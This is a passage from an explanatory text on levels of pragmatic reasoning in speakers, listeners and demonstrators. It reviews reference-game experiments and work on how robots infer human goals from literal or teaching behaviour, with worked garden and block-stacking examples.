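The second term is α times V, the speaker's utility from the basic model, averaged over meanings and words. The first term is an entropy, which measures how unpredictable the speaker's words are to someone who knows what the speaker means. It is zero for a speaker who always uses the same word for the same thing, and highest for one who chooses words at random. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret randomness as saved effort, since choosing words precisely takes care.

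The listener has no influence over the first term, so the listener's step can never lower the average utility. The speaker's step can lower it in exchange for more randomness. Whether average utility rises over the whole chain depends on α. Zaslavsky and colleagues analyse a basic case in which meanings are equally likely, words have no costs, there are as many words as meanings, and every word fits every meaning at least slightly. The best solution is a perfect code with one word for each meaning when α is above 1, and random talk that conveys nothing when α is below 1.

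The example of the walker who sometimes strays onto forbidden grass shows why. With two routes and two possible rules, each level raises the ratio ad/bc to the power α. The ratio starts at 9. At α = 2, it rises to 81 after one level and 6,561 after two, so the walker's route soon shows the rule almost perfectly. At α = 0.5, it falls to 3 and then to about 1.7, approaching 1, where the route conveys nothing about the rule. The table shows the average probability that the robot gives to the true rule, which would be 50 per cent if it guessed.

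| α | S0 and L0 | S1 and L1 | S2 and L2 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.5% | 53.6% | 50.9% | 50% |
| 1 | 59.5% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 59.5% | 80.8% | 97.1% | 100% |

At α = 0.5, the robot learns less from a walker who is trying to teach it than from one who ignores it. The walker who is trying to teach chooses so unreliably that the route becomes less informative. The robot allows for this, so the walker at the next level of reasoning has even less reason to prefer one route over the other.

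Ruling out some words for some meanings protects against this decline. In the cookie example, no speaker ever says "all" when cookies are left, so even at α = 0.5 the listener's probability for "not all" rises with each level, from 0.50 to 0.71 to 0.74, though it levels off at 0.75. Yuan and colleagues used α = 1 and tables made up mostly of zeros, so they would have been unlikely to see communication get worse. Zaslavsky and colleagues suspect that earlier simulations missed the effect because those simulations started with nearly random speakers. In their own simulation with three words and three meanings, average utility fell with depth at α = 0.9 and rose at α = 1.2. Values this low are plausible, since 0.9 also best fitted people's answers in a reference game.

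They also question whether a model of communication should favour randomness at all. Suppose a speaker is describing one of several people and can always fall back on "my friend", which fits everyone. At α = 0.5, the speaker in the standard model uses all the available words about equally often, which takes variety but tells the listener little. Zaslavsky and colleagues propose an alternative based on rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with how far a message can be compressed for a given loss of accuracy. Their speaker pays for the information that the words carry:

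$$S_t(u \mid m) \propto S_{t-1}(u)\, \exp\big(\alpha V_{t-1}(m,u)\big)$$

The new factor, S(u), is how often the speaker used the word overall at the previous step, so common words become more attractive. At α = 0.5, this speaker says "my friend" every time, which is equally uninformative but simpler. The two models fit the reference game data about equally well, with correlations of 0.98 for the standard model and 0.97 for the alternative. The standard model fit best at a depth of 1 and the alternative at a depth of 5, so an estimate of how deeply people reason depends on the model assumed.

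### The cost of planning over beliefs

In a game with one message and one reply, another level requires one more pass through the table. The computation grows much faster when both parties act over time, because a demonstrator then has to plan each move around what the observer believes at that point, which depends on everything the observer has seen.

*Emergence of Gricean Maxims from Multi-Agent Decision Theory* (Vogel, Bodoia and colleagues, 2013) studies a game in which two players search a maze of 231 squares and must both end up on the ace of spades. Players can see the card only when they are standing on it, and can't see each other. The researchers modelled the game as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), the standard model of agents who share a goal but see different things and act separately. To plan perfectly, a player has to consider every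 sequence of actions and observations the partner might have had, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. Solving Dec-POMDPs in general is NEXP-complete, so no method can solve every large case quickly.

They made the problem manageable in four ways:

- They grouped the squares into 16 regions.
- They replaced the partner's many possible beliefs with a single average.
- They assumed that the partner acts as if sure of where everything is.
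- They assumed that the partner doesn't think about the player's own beliefs, which limits the nesting to one level.

A player who ignores the partner must track its own region and the card's, which makes 256 combinations. Modelling the partner's beliefs adds a second copy of both regions, which raises the number to 65,536. By the same count, one more level would need about 16.8 million. Vogel and colleagues describe a smaller number, the 12.3 million positions of the two players and the card on the full board, as far too many for the methods of the time.

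From 500 random starting positions, two players who modelled their partner's beliefs both reached the card within 50 moves 90.6 per cent of the time, taking 16.6 moves on average. Two players who didn't model their partner's beliefs managed 84.4 per cent and took 19.8 moves. Mixed pairs came in between, at 87.2 per cent. However, the simpler players also couldn't speak, so much of the gain may have come from being able to report where the card was. The experiment also doesn't show what a further level of reasoning would have added.

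Nobody had programmed the talking players to be truthful. Early in training, they tried some strategies in which they gave false locations or failed to report the card, but these disappeared because they led to fewer successes. The players could say only "top", "bottom", "left", "right" and "middle", so one that found the card in the lower left corner alternated between "left" and "bottom".

*Implicatures and Nested Beliefs in Approximate Decentralized-POMDPs* (Vogel, Potts and Jurafsky, 2013) adds a deeper listener, equivalent to L1 here, which needs a third copy of the possible states. The paper tests this listener only on a small reference game with three people: the first has a moustache, the second has a moustache and glasses, and the third has glasses and a hat. The listener correctly inferred that "glasses" meant the second person, because "hat" fits only the third, and that "moustache"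 therefore meant the first.

For the maze, the researchers used a listener who reasons about a literal speaker, one who always says whichever phrase best describes the location. If this speaker says "top", the card is probably not in a top corner, because "top left" or "top right" would have been better. This inference is in the right direction but much too strong. Taken literally, "top" left the listener about as uncertain as if the card could be on any of 102 squares. The inference reduced that to 11, but when human players said just "top", the locations they meant were spread over the equivalent of about 53. The researchers describe the match with human usage as idealised, and warn that their approximations can be a problem when beliefs are deeply nested.

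Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, adds communication to a related planning framework in which agents model one another. He treats a message as an action whose value depends on the beliefs it produces. Ho and colleagues value communicative demonstrations similarly, and they had to approximate the observer's beliefs even for an S1. An S2 would have to plan its route around an observer who was modelling that S1. At α = 1, this would raise the confidence of the robot watching from the garden path that the grass is forbidden from 80 to 86 per cent.

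## How many levels of reasoning do people use?

In experiments with words, most speakers behave like S1, while most listeners reason less deeply than L1. The evidence comes mainly from reference games, in which a speaker uses one word or picture to pick out an object and a listener has to find it. One series of games uses monsters and robots wearing hats or scarves.

Suppose the objects are a robot in a red hat, a green monster in a red hat and a purple monster in a blue hat. The speaker can send a picture of a green monster, a purple monster, a red hat or a blue hat, but has no picture of a robot. A listener who receives the picture of the red hat should choose the robot, because a speaker who meant the green monster could have sent its picture. Degen and Franke, in *Optimal Reasoning About Referential Expressions* (2012), call this a simple inference. It has the same structure as the cookie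 example, with the red hat in place of "some" and the green monster in place of "all".

In the complex version, the objects are a green monster in a red hat, a green monster in a blue hat and a robot in a red hat. The speaker sends a picture of a green monster, which matches both monsters, but could have identified one of them by sending a picture of the blue hat. The listener should therefore choose the monster in the red hat, because no single picture identifies it.

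A listener can solve the simple problem by imagining a speaker who picks at random among true pictures. Franke and Degen call this listener "exhaustive". The imagined speaker would always send the red hat for the robot, but only half the time for the green monster. Imagining a random speaker doesn't help in the complex problem, because two pictures are true of each green monster, so the listener has to expect the speaker to be informative, as L1 does.

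| Listener | Simple problem | Complex problem |
|---|---|---|
| Literal (L0) | guesses | guesses |
| Exhaustive | solves | guesses |
| Pragmatic (L1) | solves | solves |

Speakers face similar problems. If the target is the green monster in the first set, S1 sends the green monster because the red hat also fits the robot. In the second set, each of the two pictures that fit the green monster in the red hat also fits another object, so S1 has no preference. To see that the green monster is the better choice, a speaker has to consider how the listener will reason about the alternatives.

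About 30 people played each role in Degen and Franke's experiments. Four years later, Franke and Degen ran larger versions and analysed data from 51 listeners and 50 speakers. The table shows how often people made the best choice. Guessing between the two true options would score 50 per cent.

| Players | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners, 2012 | 79% | 54% |
| Listeners, 2016 | 77% | 57% |
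| Speakers, 2012 | 95% | 50% |
| Speakers, 2016 | 82% | 53% |

### One kind of listener or several?

Franke and Degen first tried a model in which every speaker is an S1 and every listener an L1. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the average choices. They then estimated a level for each person from 66 trials, which included 12 simple and 12 complex problems. They estimated that 30 per cent of listeners were literal, 56 per cent exhaustive and only 14 per cent L1, and that 12 per cent of speakers were literal, 84 per cent S1 and 4 per cent deeper than S1.

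If each of these listeners reasoned as their type does, without error, the group would solve 85 per cent of the simple problems and 57 per cent of the complex ones. The real listeners made some mistakes on simple problems but scored the same 57 per cent on complex ones. So an average slightly above chance can come from a few people who usually solve the problem and many who guess.

A mixed population can fit almost any data, so Franke and Degen used a comparison that penalises this flexibility. For listeners, the data favoured the mixture by about 36 billion to one, even over a population with 95 per cent L1. For speakers, the data favoured a population with 95 per cent S1 over the mixture by about four to one, but strongly disfavoured one with 99 per cent.

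Differences in the rationality parameter, α, can't explain everything that differences in level can. With equal priors, L1's chance of solving the simple problem follows the same formula as in the cookie example, and its chance of solving the complex one is (1 + 2^α) / (3 + 2^α). Both rise with α, reaching 0.94 and 0.89 at α = 4, so a listener who almost always solves simple problems but guesses at complex ones doesn't fit L1 at any α. However, Franke and Degen had to assume that everyone in the same role shared one α and that nobody changed level during the game.

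The difference between speakers and listeners comes partly from how the levels are numbered. S1 and the exhaustive listener each take one step of reasoning about the other person, while L1 takes two. Most people in both roles took one step.

### A challenge to the founding study

Frank and Goodman's 2012 study seemed to show that listeners reason as L1 even when they answer only one question. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) sorted that study's trials by what they required of the listener. In about a third, the word fitted only one object. In about 40 per cent, reasoning could not settle which object the speaker meant. Only about 17 per cent were like the game with the blue square, where reasoning about the speaker favours one object. In the remaining 8 per cent or so, such reasoning could help rule an object out.

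A model can therefore match the overall results well even if its account of the speaker adds little. Sikos and colleagues compared L1 at α = 1 with a literal listener who considers only the objects the word fits and weights them by their prior probability. To measure these priors, they asked other people to guess which object a speaker meant by an incomprehensible word.

In a new version of the experiment, 3,374 people each answered one question as a speaker, a listener or a judge of the priors. The literal model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with listeners' choices, slightly but reliably higher than L1's 0.87. Where the two models made different predictions, the correlations were 0.84 for the literal model and 0.69 for L1.

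The crucial trials showed a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. L1 should choose the blue boot after either "blue" or "boot", because the speaker could have identified the other objects with "mitt" or "green". In a second experiment, Sikos and colleagues used only this kind of trial. In a third, they told listeners they had to work with a bomb squad to save their city. The table shows how often listeners chose the blue boot, or its equivalent in other colours and shapes.

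| Experiment | After a colour word | After a shape word |
|---|---|---|
| Original story | 49% | 46% |
| Only this kind of trial | 64% | 45% |
| Bomb story | 61% | 37% |

People found the bomb story more engaging, but it didn't make them more pragmatic. Sikos and colleagues suggest that people usually name objects with nouns, so a colour word by itself is unexpected and may prompt listeners to think about why the speaker chose it. The basic model can't explain the difference. Speakers in the same game chose the more informative word 97 per cent of the time when it was a shape word and 89 per cent when it was a colour word.

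These results are closer to Franke and Degen's than they first appear. The boot problem has the same structure as the complex monster problem. Every object has one colour word and one shape word, so an exhaustive listener does no better than a literal one. If only 14 per cent of listeners were L1 and the rest guessed, about 57 per cent would choose the blue boot. In the second and third experiments, listeners chose the target somewhat more often than this for colour words and much less often for shape words.

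The measured priors may also give the literal model an advantage. Sikos and colleagues acknowledge that people who guess what a speaker probably meant are already thinking about the speaker, so the priors may include some pragmatic reasoning. The literal model is equivalent to L1 at α = 0, so the comparison covers only two settings of the same parameter. A weakly pragmatic listener, with α between 0 and 1, might have fitted better than either.

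Sikos and colleagues cite two earlier follow-ups, including one by a team that included Frank and Goodman, that also found little pragmatic reasoning on these trials. In response, the researchers in both cases modified the model, for example by changing the speaker's rationality or the depth of reasoning.

Answering only one question could also give people too little chance to understand the game. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Speak before you listen*, gave 120 people a series of trials in both roles. Extra trials as a listener made no detectable difference. But people who played the speaker first then reliably chose the pragmatic object after both colour and shape words, while people who listened first did not. Franke and Degen's listeners all began with four practice trials as speakers, which may have helped them.

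### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A correct choice doesn't show how someone reached it. In *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task*, Mayn and Demberg (2023) repeated the monster game and then asked listeners to explain their choices. For 27.5 per cent of the correct answers to simple problems, the explanation involved neither the expected reasoning nor guessing. Most of these people had chosen the object that looked most like the message. For example, the robot's hat faced the same way as the hat in the message, while the monster's faced the other way. Many people who used such shortcuts scored nearly perfectly, so they would have looked like skilled reasoners from their scores alone.

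The researchers changed the game to see how much these shortcuts mattered. In the repeat, the odds of a correct answer were about 8.7 times as high on simple problems as on complex ones. When they swapped some features that had pictures with some that didn't, this ratio fell to 1.6 and was no longer statistically reliable. Another version provided pictures for every feature, including the robot. The red hat then gave no reason to prefer the robot in the simple problem, but the odds of choosing the "correct" object were still 3.2 times as high on simple problems as on complex ones.

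Replacing the monsters with coloured shapes removed nearly all of these shortcuts. The advantage for simple problems was then about 3.5 times, and listeners still fell into groups resembling the literal, exhaustive and L1 types, plus a very small group who did worse than chance. Listeners therefore seem to differ in how they reason, but the original pictures made it hard to tell which type each listener was.

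People's later explanations of their choices can also be inaccurate. But when people saw a simple problem twice, 89 per cent of those who described the expected reasoning chose correctly both times, compared with 32 per cent of those who said they had guessed. Mayn and Demberg also report in *Sources of variability in a pragmatic reference game* that people who were better at reasoning, or at working out what others think, did better in the game, and that working memory mattered less.

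### Deeper reasoning or a higher α?

Even without shortcuts, a listener's confidence may not reveal their level. In the cookie example, L1 at α = 2 and L2 at α = 1 both give "not all" a probability of 5/6 after hearing "some". The speakers they imagine also behave identically, saying "some" one time in five when they know that Alex ate all the cookies. This equality follows from the formulas, not from any of the experiments.

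Other problems can separate these two listeners, but not easily. In the complex monster problem, L1 at α = 2 gives the right object a probability of 5/7, or 0.714, while L2 at α = 1 gives it 9/13, or 0.692. If people choose in proportion to these probabilities, a researcher would need thousands of answers from one person to tell which listener described them, and Franke and Degen gave each person only 12 complex problems.

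Their method works because the exhaustive listener and L1 behave very differently on complex problems, but it can't show how far beyond L1 the best listeners reason. Averages across people are even less informative, because the reasoning depth that fits them best can depend on the model, as it did for Zaslavsky and colleagues.

### A level can depend on the partner

People may use fewer levels of reasoning with a particular speaker than they are capable of. Mayn and colleagues tested this by comparing how listeners interpreted messages attributed to adults and to four-year-olds, using only simple problems with coloured shapes. Listeners divided 100 points among three objects according to how likely they thought each was to be the one the speaker meant. In the first experiment, with 79 listeners, the right object received an average of 70.8 points when the message was attributed to an adult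 and 57.3 when it was attributed to a child.

However, the story said that the children had been sending messages to an alien, which might itself have made listeners expect odd messages. In a second experiment, with 160 listeners, the researchers removed the alien and showed photographs of a child. The averages were 70.7 and 62.2, a smaller but still reliable difference. In another version, which described the child but had no alien or photographs, they found only a trend in the same direction. Listeners may need a vivid reminder of who the speaker is before they adjust.

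People varied widely around these averages. Some listeners gave the two possible objects equal scores even when the speaker was an adult, and about 40 per cent of the explanations in the adult condition described guessing. These people were probably literal listeners, since few adults would assume that another adult can't make this inference. When the speaker was a child, more people gave equal scores, and those who drew the inference were less sure of it.

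Mayn and colleagues model the adjustment as uncertainty about whether the speaker is literal or pragmatic. Even a listener who is certain the speaker is literal should give the right object a probability of 2/3, as the exhaustive listener does. The average probabilities for the child speaker were lower than this, so doubt about the child's ability can't be the only explanation. Some listeners must have responded literally or made mistakes with the probabilities.

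One listener's explanation shows how such a mistake can arise. They thought there was a 25 per cent chance that the child had considered only colour, and gave this as the chance that the obvious answer was wrong. But a child who ignored the alternatives would often send the best message by luck, so by Mayn and colleagues' model the chance of the competitor should have been about 11 per cent. The listener had reasoned about the speaker's level as the theory suggests, but hadn't applied Bayes' rule correctly.

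### Economic games and nested thoughts

Economists have also studied how far people reason about one another. In a well-known game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and says 33. Someone who expects everyone else to say 33 says 22, and each further step brings the number closer to zero. Cognitive hierarchy models assume that players take different numbers of steps and that each expects the others to take fewer.

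Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (*Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, 2023) report that people most often take one or two steps of reasoning in a variety of economic games. Some groups have averaged four or five, but only when researchers selected people for analytic skill or offered large rewards. This agrees well with results from the reference games, where most people take one step and a minority of listeners take two.

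But stopping early in these games can be sensible. If nearly everyone in a large group says 33, the winning number is 22, and a player who reasons far enough to say 10 does worse than the people who said 33. Players may therefore take few steps because of what they expect of others, as with the listeners who made weaker inferences from a child's message. The number game is also competitive, whereas speakers and listeners in reference games want the same outcome.

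Some psychologists have argued that people can follow much longer chains of thoughts about thoughts, often four or five levels deep. Wilson and colleagues found that the stories used to support this claim let people answer correctly without following the whole chain. In one nine-level question, 14 of the 16 shorter chains led to the same answer as the full one.

They wrote new stories in which the characters' beliefs differed more. One question asked where Peter thinks that Mary thinks that Mum thinks that Dad thinks that Gran thinks a drawing is. On five-level questions, people were right 80 per cent of the time with the old stories but only 17 per cent with the new ones, when guessing would score about 14 per cent. Large bonuses, encouragement and a series of easier questions raised the score on the new stories to 45 per cent. Even with this help, most people were right on both stories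 only at the first two levels.

Keeping track of five characters is probably harder than thinking back and forth about one partner, so these figures don't translate directly into levels such as L1 or S2. But like the monsters' hats, they show that people can pass a test of deep reasoning by using a shallow shortcut.

### What about demonstrations?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns words, or pictures that stand for words. The demonstration experiments described earlier mainly compared literal and communicative behaviour, so they provide little evidence about whether people reason at higher levels. The risky jumps in Ho and colleagues' work suggest that people who teach expect observers to infer their intentions, as the literal learner L0 does. But the jumps don't show that the demonstrators expected observers to recognise them as a lesson, as S2 demonstrators would.

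Demonstrations show a similar difference between senders and receivers. The difference in Ho and colleagues' grid games and Ying and colleagues' rooms is consistent with senders being S1 and most receivers being literal, though telling receivers that a demonstration is a lesson tests their reasoning only indirectly.

Estimates from reference games may not apply to demonstrations, because a literal observer of actions already has to infer what someone wants, whereas the literal listener (L0) in a word game does not. If people can manage only one or two steps of reasoning, L1 could be harder to reach with demonstrations than with words. But inferring goals from actions may take so little effort that it doesn't count towards the limit.

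Depth is just as hard to separate from α. In the grass example, S2 at α = 1 crosses permitted grass five times in six, and so does S1 at an α of about 1.5. With real demonstrations, κ, the weight a person puts on teaching, could also explain the behavior. Someone who makes a long detour to show that a tile is safe may be thinking about how the learner will interpret the detour, or may care more about what the learner comes to believe.

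## What happens when the learner assumes the wrong level?

A learner can rarely be sure how deeply a person is reasoning, so it will sometimes guess wrong. If the robot that sees someone on the pavement mistakes a lesson for an ordinary walk, it will be less sure than it should be that grass is forbidden (2/3 instead of 4/5). If it mistakes an ordinary walk for a lesson, it will be too sure. Milli and Dragan asked which assumption is safer and concluded that robots should probably take people literally.

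### A ranking of four pairs

They use the same kind of game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The shared payoff, U, can be the reward the robot goes on to earn or the accuracy of its guess about what the human wants. Their theorem ranks the four possible pairs:

$$U(S_1, L_1) \ge U(S_1, L_0) \ge U(S_0, L_0) \ge U(S_0, L_1)$$

The proof uses two definitions. A learner's best response to a human does at least as well with that human as any other way of learning would. A human's improving response to a learner only has to do at least as well with that learner as the human's previous behaviour did. This second requirement is weak on purpose, since real teachers seldom find the best possible lesson. L0 is the best response to S0, S1 is an improving response to L0, and L1 is the best response to S1. Each step in the ranking follows from one of these facts:

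- L1 is the best response to S1, so U(S1, L1) ≥ U(S1, L0).
- S1 improves on S0 when the learner is L0, so U(S1, L0) ≥ U(S0, L0).
- L0 is the best response to S0, so U(S0, L0) ≥ U(S0, L1).

The same argument works for any two neighbouring levels.

To see the ranking in the garden, suppose that the two rules are equally likely and that the robot has to act on its conclusion. As in the block game, it gains 10 points for being right, loses 10 for being wrong, and loses 5 for asking first. Both robots are certain of the rule when they see someone on the grass. When they see someone on the pavement, the literal robot assigns a probability of 2/3 to the grass being forbidden. This is below the 0.75 threshold for acting without asking, so it asks. The pragmatic robot assigns 4/5, which is above the threshold, so it treats the grass as forbidden. The last column shows the results when the deduction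 for asking is 6 points, which lowers the threshold to 0.70 but doesn't change either robot's choices.

| Walker and robot | Average points, question costs 5 | Average points, question costs 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Communicative walker, pragmatic robot | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| Communicative walker, literal robot | 6.88 | 6.25 |
| Literal walker, literal robot | 6.25 | 5.50 |
| Literal walker, pragmatic robot | 5.00 | 5.00 |

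### Which mistake costs more?

The literal robot has the better worst case here, 6.25 points against 5.00. This is always true under the theorem's assumptions, because a literal robot does worst with a literal human, and no other robot does better with that human.

The theorem also ranks a literal robot with a communicative human above a pragmatic robot with a literal human. Milli and Dragan take this to show that mistaking a literal human for a communicative one is worse than the reverse. But the two pairs differ in the human as well as the robot, and a designer can only choose the robot. The designer needs to know how much the robot loses by making the wrong assumption about a given human, and the theorem doesn't bound that loss for either kind of human.

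Payoffs of 1.0, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6, for example, satisfy the ranking. Treating a communicative person as literal then lowers the payoff by 0.3, while treating a literal person as communicative lowers it by only 0.05. A designer should then assume that people are communicative whenever more than one in seven are. Milli and Dragan don't make this comparison, but it changes the practical advice that follows from their proof.

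Both cases occur in the garden. When the penalty for a question is 5 points, a robot loses about 0.6 points by wrongly taking the walker literally and 1.25 by wrongly assuming the walker is teaching, so the pragmatic robot is better only if more than two thirds of walkers are communicative. When the penalty is 6 points, the losses are 1.25 and 0.5, and the pragmatic robot is better if more than two sevenths of walkers are communicative.

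The theorem also assumes that people who try to teach do at least as well as those who don't. This assumption can fail when the walker sometimes strays onto forbidden grass. At α = 0.5, a literal robot that guesses the likelier rule is right 70 per cent of the time with the literal walker, but only 63 per cent with the walker who is trying to teach.

### A person who can't correct the robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend pragmatic robots with an example in which a literal robot can't be corrected. A human and a robot have stacked two blocks. Each will add one more, and the human goes first. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

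A literal human who wants the wide shape has to put a block at the side, and one who wants the tall shape may do either. A block at the side is therefore like a walk on the pavement. If the literal robot started with a probability b that the human wants the wide shape, then after seeing a block at the side it believes this with probability

$$\frac{2b}{1 + b}$$

At even odds, this is the familiar 2/3. But if b is below 1/3, it is below 1/2, and the robot puts its own block on top. If the human puts a block on top instead, the robot puts one at the side. They build the tall shape either way, so a human who wants the wide one cannot get it. A pragmatic robot takes a block at the side to mean "wide" and a block on top to mean "tall", so the human can get either shape.

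Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this makes a pragmatic robot more responsive to what people do, even when its model of the person is inaccurate. However, a literal human who wants the tall shape puts a block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wrong thing. If b is 0.2, and each correct block earns a point while each incorrect one loses a point, the four payoffs, in the order of the ranking, are 2.0, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2. Either wrong assumption lowers the payoff by 0.4 points on average.

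These averages don't show how each robot's success depends on the goal. With the literal robot, people who want the wide shape never get it. With the pragmatic robot, literal people who want the wide shape always get it, and those who want the tall one get it half the time. A designer who cares about the goal that is met least often, and not just the type of human the robot serves worst, could therefore prefer the pragmatic robot.

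This solution also depends on people noticing small differences. Someone who wants the tall shape has to avoid putting a block at the side, although the literal robot they imagine would usually complete the tall shape anyway. In the model, with the imagined robot's reliability set to 1 as in the study, putting the block on top is better by 0.44 points when b is 0.2 but by only 0.017 points when b is 0.01. No people took part in the study, and its guarantees apply only to tasks in which signalling carries no penalty, unlike crossing wet grass.

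### A literal robot watches real lessons

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on the coloured-tile walks that Ho and colleagues had collected. A literal robot and a pragmatic robot watched each walk and guessed which of the eight reward functions the person had. Both robots modelled people using settings that the earlier research had fitted to these walks.

As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But when people were teaching, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one, which the theorem rules out if the model of teachers is correct. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment shows no benefit from assuming that people are teaching, but doesn't establish that the assumption did harm. The pragmatic robot did better with simulated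 teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers don't follow it exactly.

One possible explanation is that some people in the teaching condition weren't teaching. Milli and Dragan checked which model fitted each person better. The literal model fitted better for 89.7 per cent of those who were just playing, but the communicative model fitted better for only 70.0 per cent of those who were supposed to teach. When they simulated a group in which 70 per cent of people were communicative, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's accuracy barely changed.

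In a second simulation, each person switched between the two kinds of behaviour from one move to the next. The mixture that best fitted the group as a whole used the communicative model for each move half the time. Mixing even 1 per cent of either model into the other gave a far better fit than the other alone, probably because a pure model gives almost no probability to some moves that real people made. When every simulated person used the communicative model half the time, the pragmatic robot was right 97 per cent of the time. When Milli and Dragan gave each simulated person the share estimated for a real one, accuracy fell to 90 per cent again, so the differences between people lowered accuracy more than the average mixture did.

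Neither simulation explains the whole result, because a pragmatic robot with 90 per cent accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must differ from the model in some other way, and Milli and Dragan don't know what it is. They consider this uncertainty the best reason to use a literal robot, which performed better despite the difference. The precaution is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from a single small game in which people had only eight rules to teach.

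### Better predictions and worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to remedy the problem by giving the robot a more accurate model of people, the mixture that switches between moves. This model predicted people's walks much better, but the robot's guesses about the reward function didn't improve.

They prove that a better predictor can even be worse for inference, using an example with nine observations. In garden terms, suppose that a robot wants to know whether people are heading for the shed or the gate, and considers the two equally likely. It has a record of nine walks:

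| Destination | Left path | Middle path | Right path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shed (3 walks) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gate (6 walks) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A matches these proportions exactly. Model B also matches them for the shed, but it predicts that people going to the gate take the middle path two thirds of the time and the right path one third, when the proportions are actually the other way round. Model A therefore gives the recorded walks four times the probability that Model B does.

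When the learner infers the destination instead, only the three walks on the middle path matter, because the left and right paths reveal the destination under both models. Model A gives each destination a probability of 1/2, so the combined probability of the three true destinations is 1/8, or 0.125. Model B gives the gate a probability of 2/3, and two of the three walkers were going there, so the combined probability is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.148. The paper misprints the square as a cube here, which would put Model B below Model A, but its own example gives 0.148.

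Model B does better because its mistake about the paths offsets a mistake in the prior. The robot's prior treats the destinations as equally likely, but twice as many of the recorded walks go to the gate. With the correct prior, Model A would score 0.148 and Model B 0.128. This probably doesn't explain what went wrong with the tiles, where each person gave eight walks, apparently one for every reward function.

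A better predictor can also fail because it is accurate about the wrong details. A model that captures how people pause and double back will predict their walks well, but those details may have little to do with which colours are safe. If the model is slightly wrong about the few moves that do distinguish safe colours from unsafe ones, the robot will draw worse conclusions from it than from a cruder model that gets those moves right.

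Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much such errors matter in general. They first show that for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a possible human whose behaviour differs from the learner's model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong. However, they construct this human by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the demonstrations, and they think people are unlikely to differ from a model in this way.

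Their second result gives a limit on the error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the average squared distance between the inferred reward parameters and the true ones. On the right, D measures how far the learner's model of people (π with a tilde) is from their real behaviour (π with a star), averaged over the situations they encounter. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. The limit applies if, roughly, making something more rewarding never makes people return to an option they had come to like less. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this condition fails.

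They also had ten people play a spacecraft-landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of where the players wanted to land improved steadily as the researchers moved its model of them from near-perfect play towards the imitation.

This is compatible with Milli and Dragan's proof, because reducing the maximum possible error doesn't mean that every improvement to the model reduces the actual error. Also, the players in the landing game weren't trying to teach anyone, so the experiment doesn't show whether better models of teachers would help.

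Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and found that using the wrong model of a person harmed inference far more than the differences between biases did. In one case, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A learner who assumes the person plans well concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one.

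Mistakes about what a person could have done are a particular risk for pragmatic learners. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman et al., 2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they had no real chance to judge the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't realise this learns that the shopper likes flashy packaging. Suppose that in the garden, a chain the robot hasn't noticed keeps everyone off the grass. A walk on the pavement is then no evidence about the rule, so its probability should stay at 1/2. The literal robot assigns it 2/3 and the pragmatic robot 4/5, so reading the walk as a lesson makes the mistake worse. Freedman and colleagues found that some errors of this kind do much less harm than others, so designers may be able to favour the less harmful ones.

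### Partners at different levels in language

Assuming the wrong level did less harm in simulations with words. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz had a neural network learn colour and shape words from a speaker, then choose which of several images the speaker meant. Each message named the target's colour, its shape or both, and every word carried a penalty. In the numbering used here, the speakers were S1 and S2 and the listeners L0 and L1. The table shows how often each listener chose correctly among five images, using word meanings it had already learned.

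| Listener | With S1 | With S2 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 85.5% | 80.5% |
| L1 | 85.6% | 81.2% |

L1 did significantly better than L0 with S2, and about the same with S1. Changing the speaker mattered much more than changing the listener. S2's messages are shorter because they rely on the listener to infer more. Even L1 did better with S1's longer messages, because the network hadn't learned the words perfectly.

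Longer messages also helped while the network was learning. An L0 learner tested with S1 scored 80.7 per cent if it had learned from S1 and 79.1 per cent if it had learned from S2. An L1 learner scored 84.8 and 83.2 per cent respectively.

The simulations leave out the case that worries Milli and Dragan, in which the listener mistakes a literal speaker for a communicative one. Even the simpler speaker is an S1, who chooses words for what the listener will infer, so the listeners either matched the speaker or underestimated it. Assuming communication looks harmless in these results, but they don't show whether it is harmless when the speaker is literal.

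### Finding out, staying unsure, or changing the lesson

The garden example gives a rough idea of how much different remedies might help. Suppose that half of all walkers are communicative and that asking a question loses 5 points. A robot that can't tell the walkers apart does best by behaving like the literal robot, which earns 6.56 points on average. The average would rise to 6.88 if the robot knew each walker's type, or if every walker taught but the robot still took them literally. It would rise to 7.50 if every walker taught and the robot knew it.

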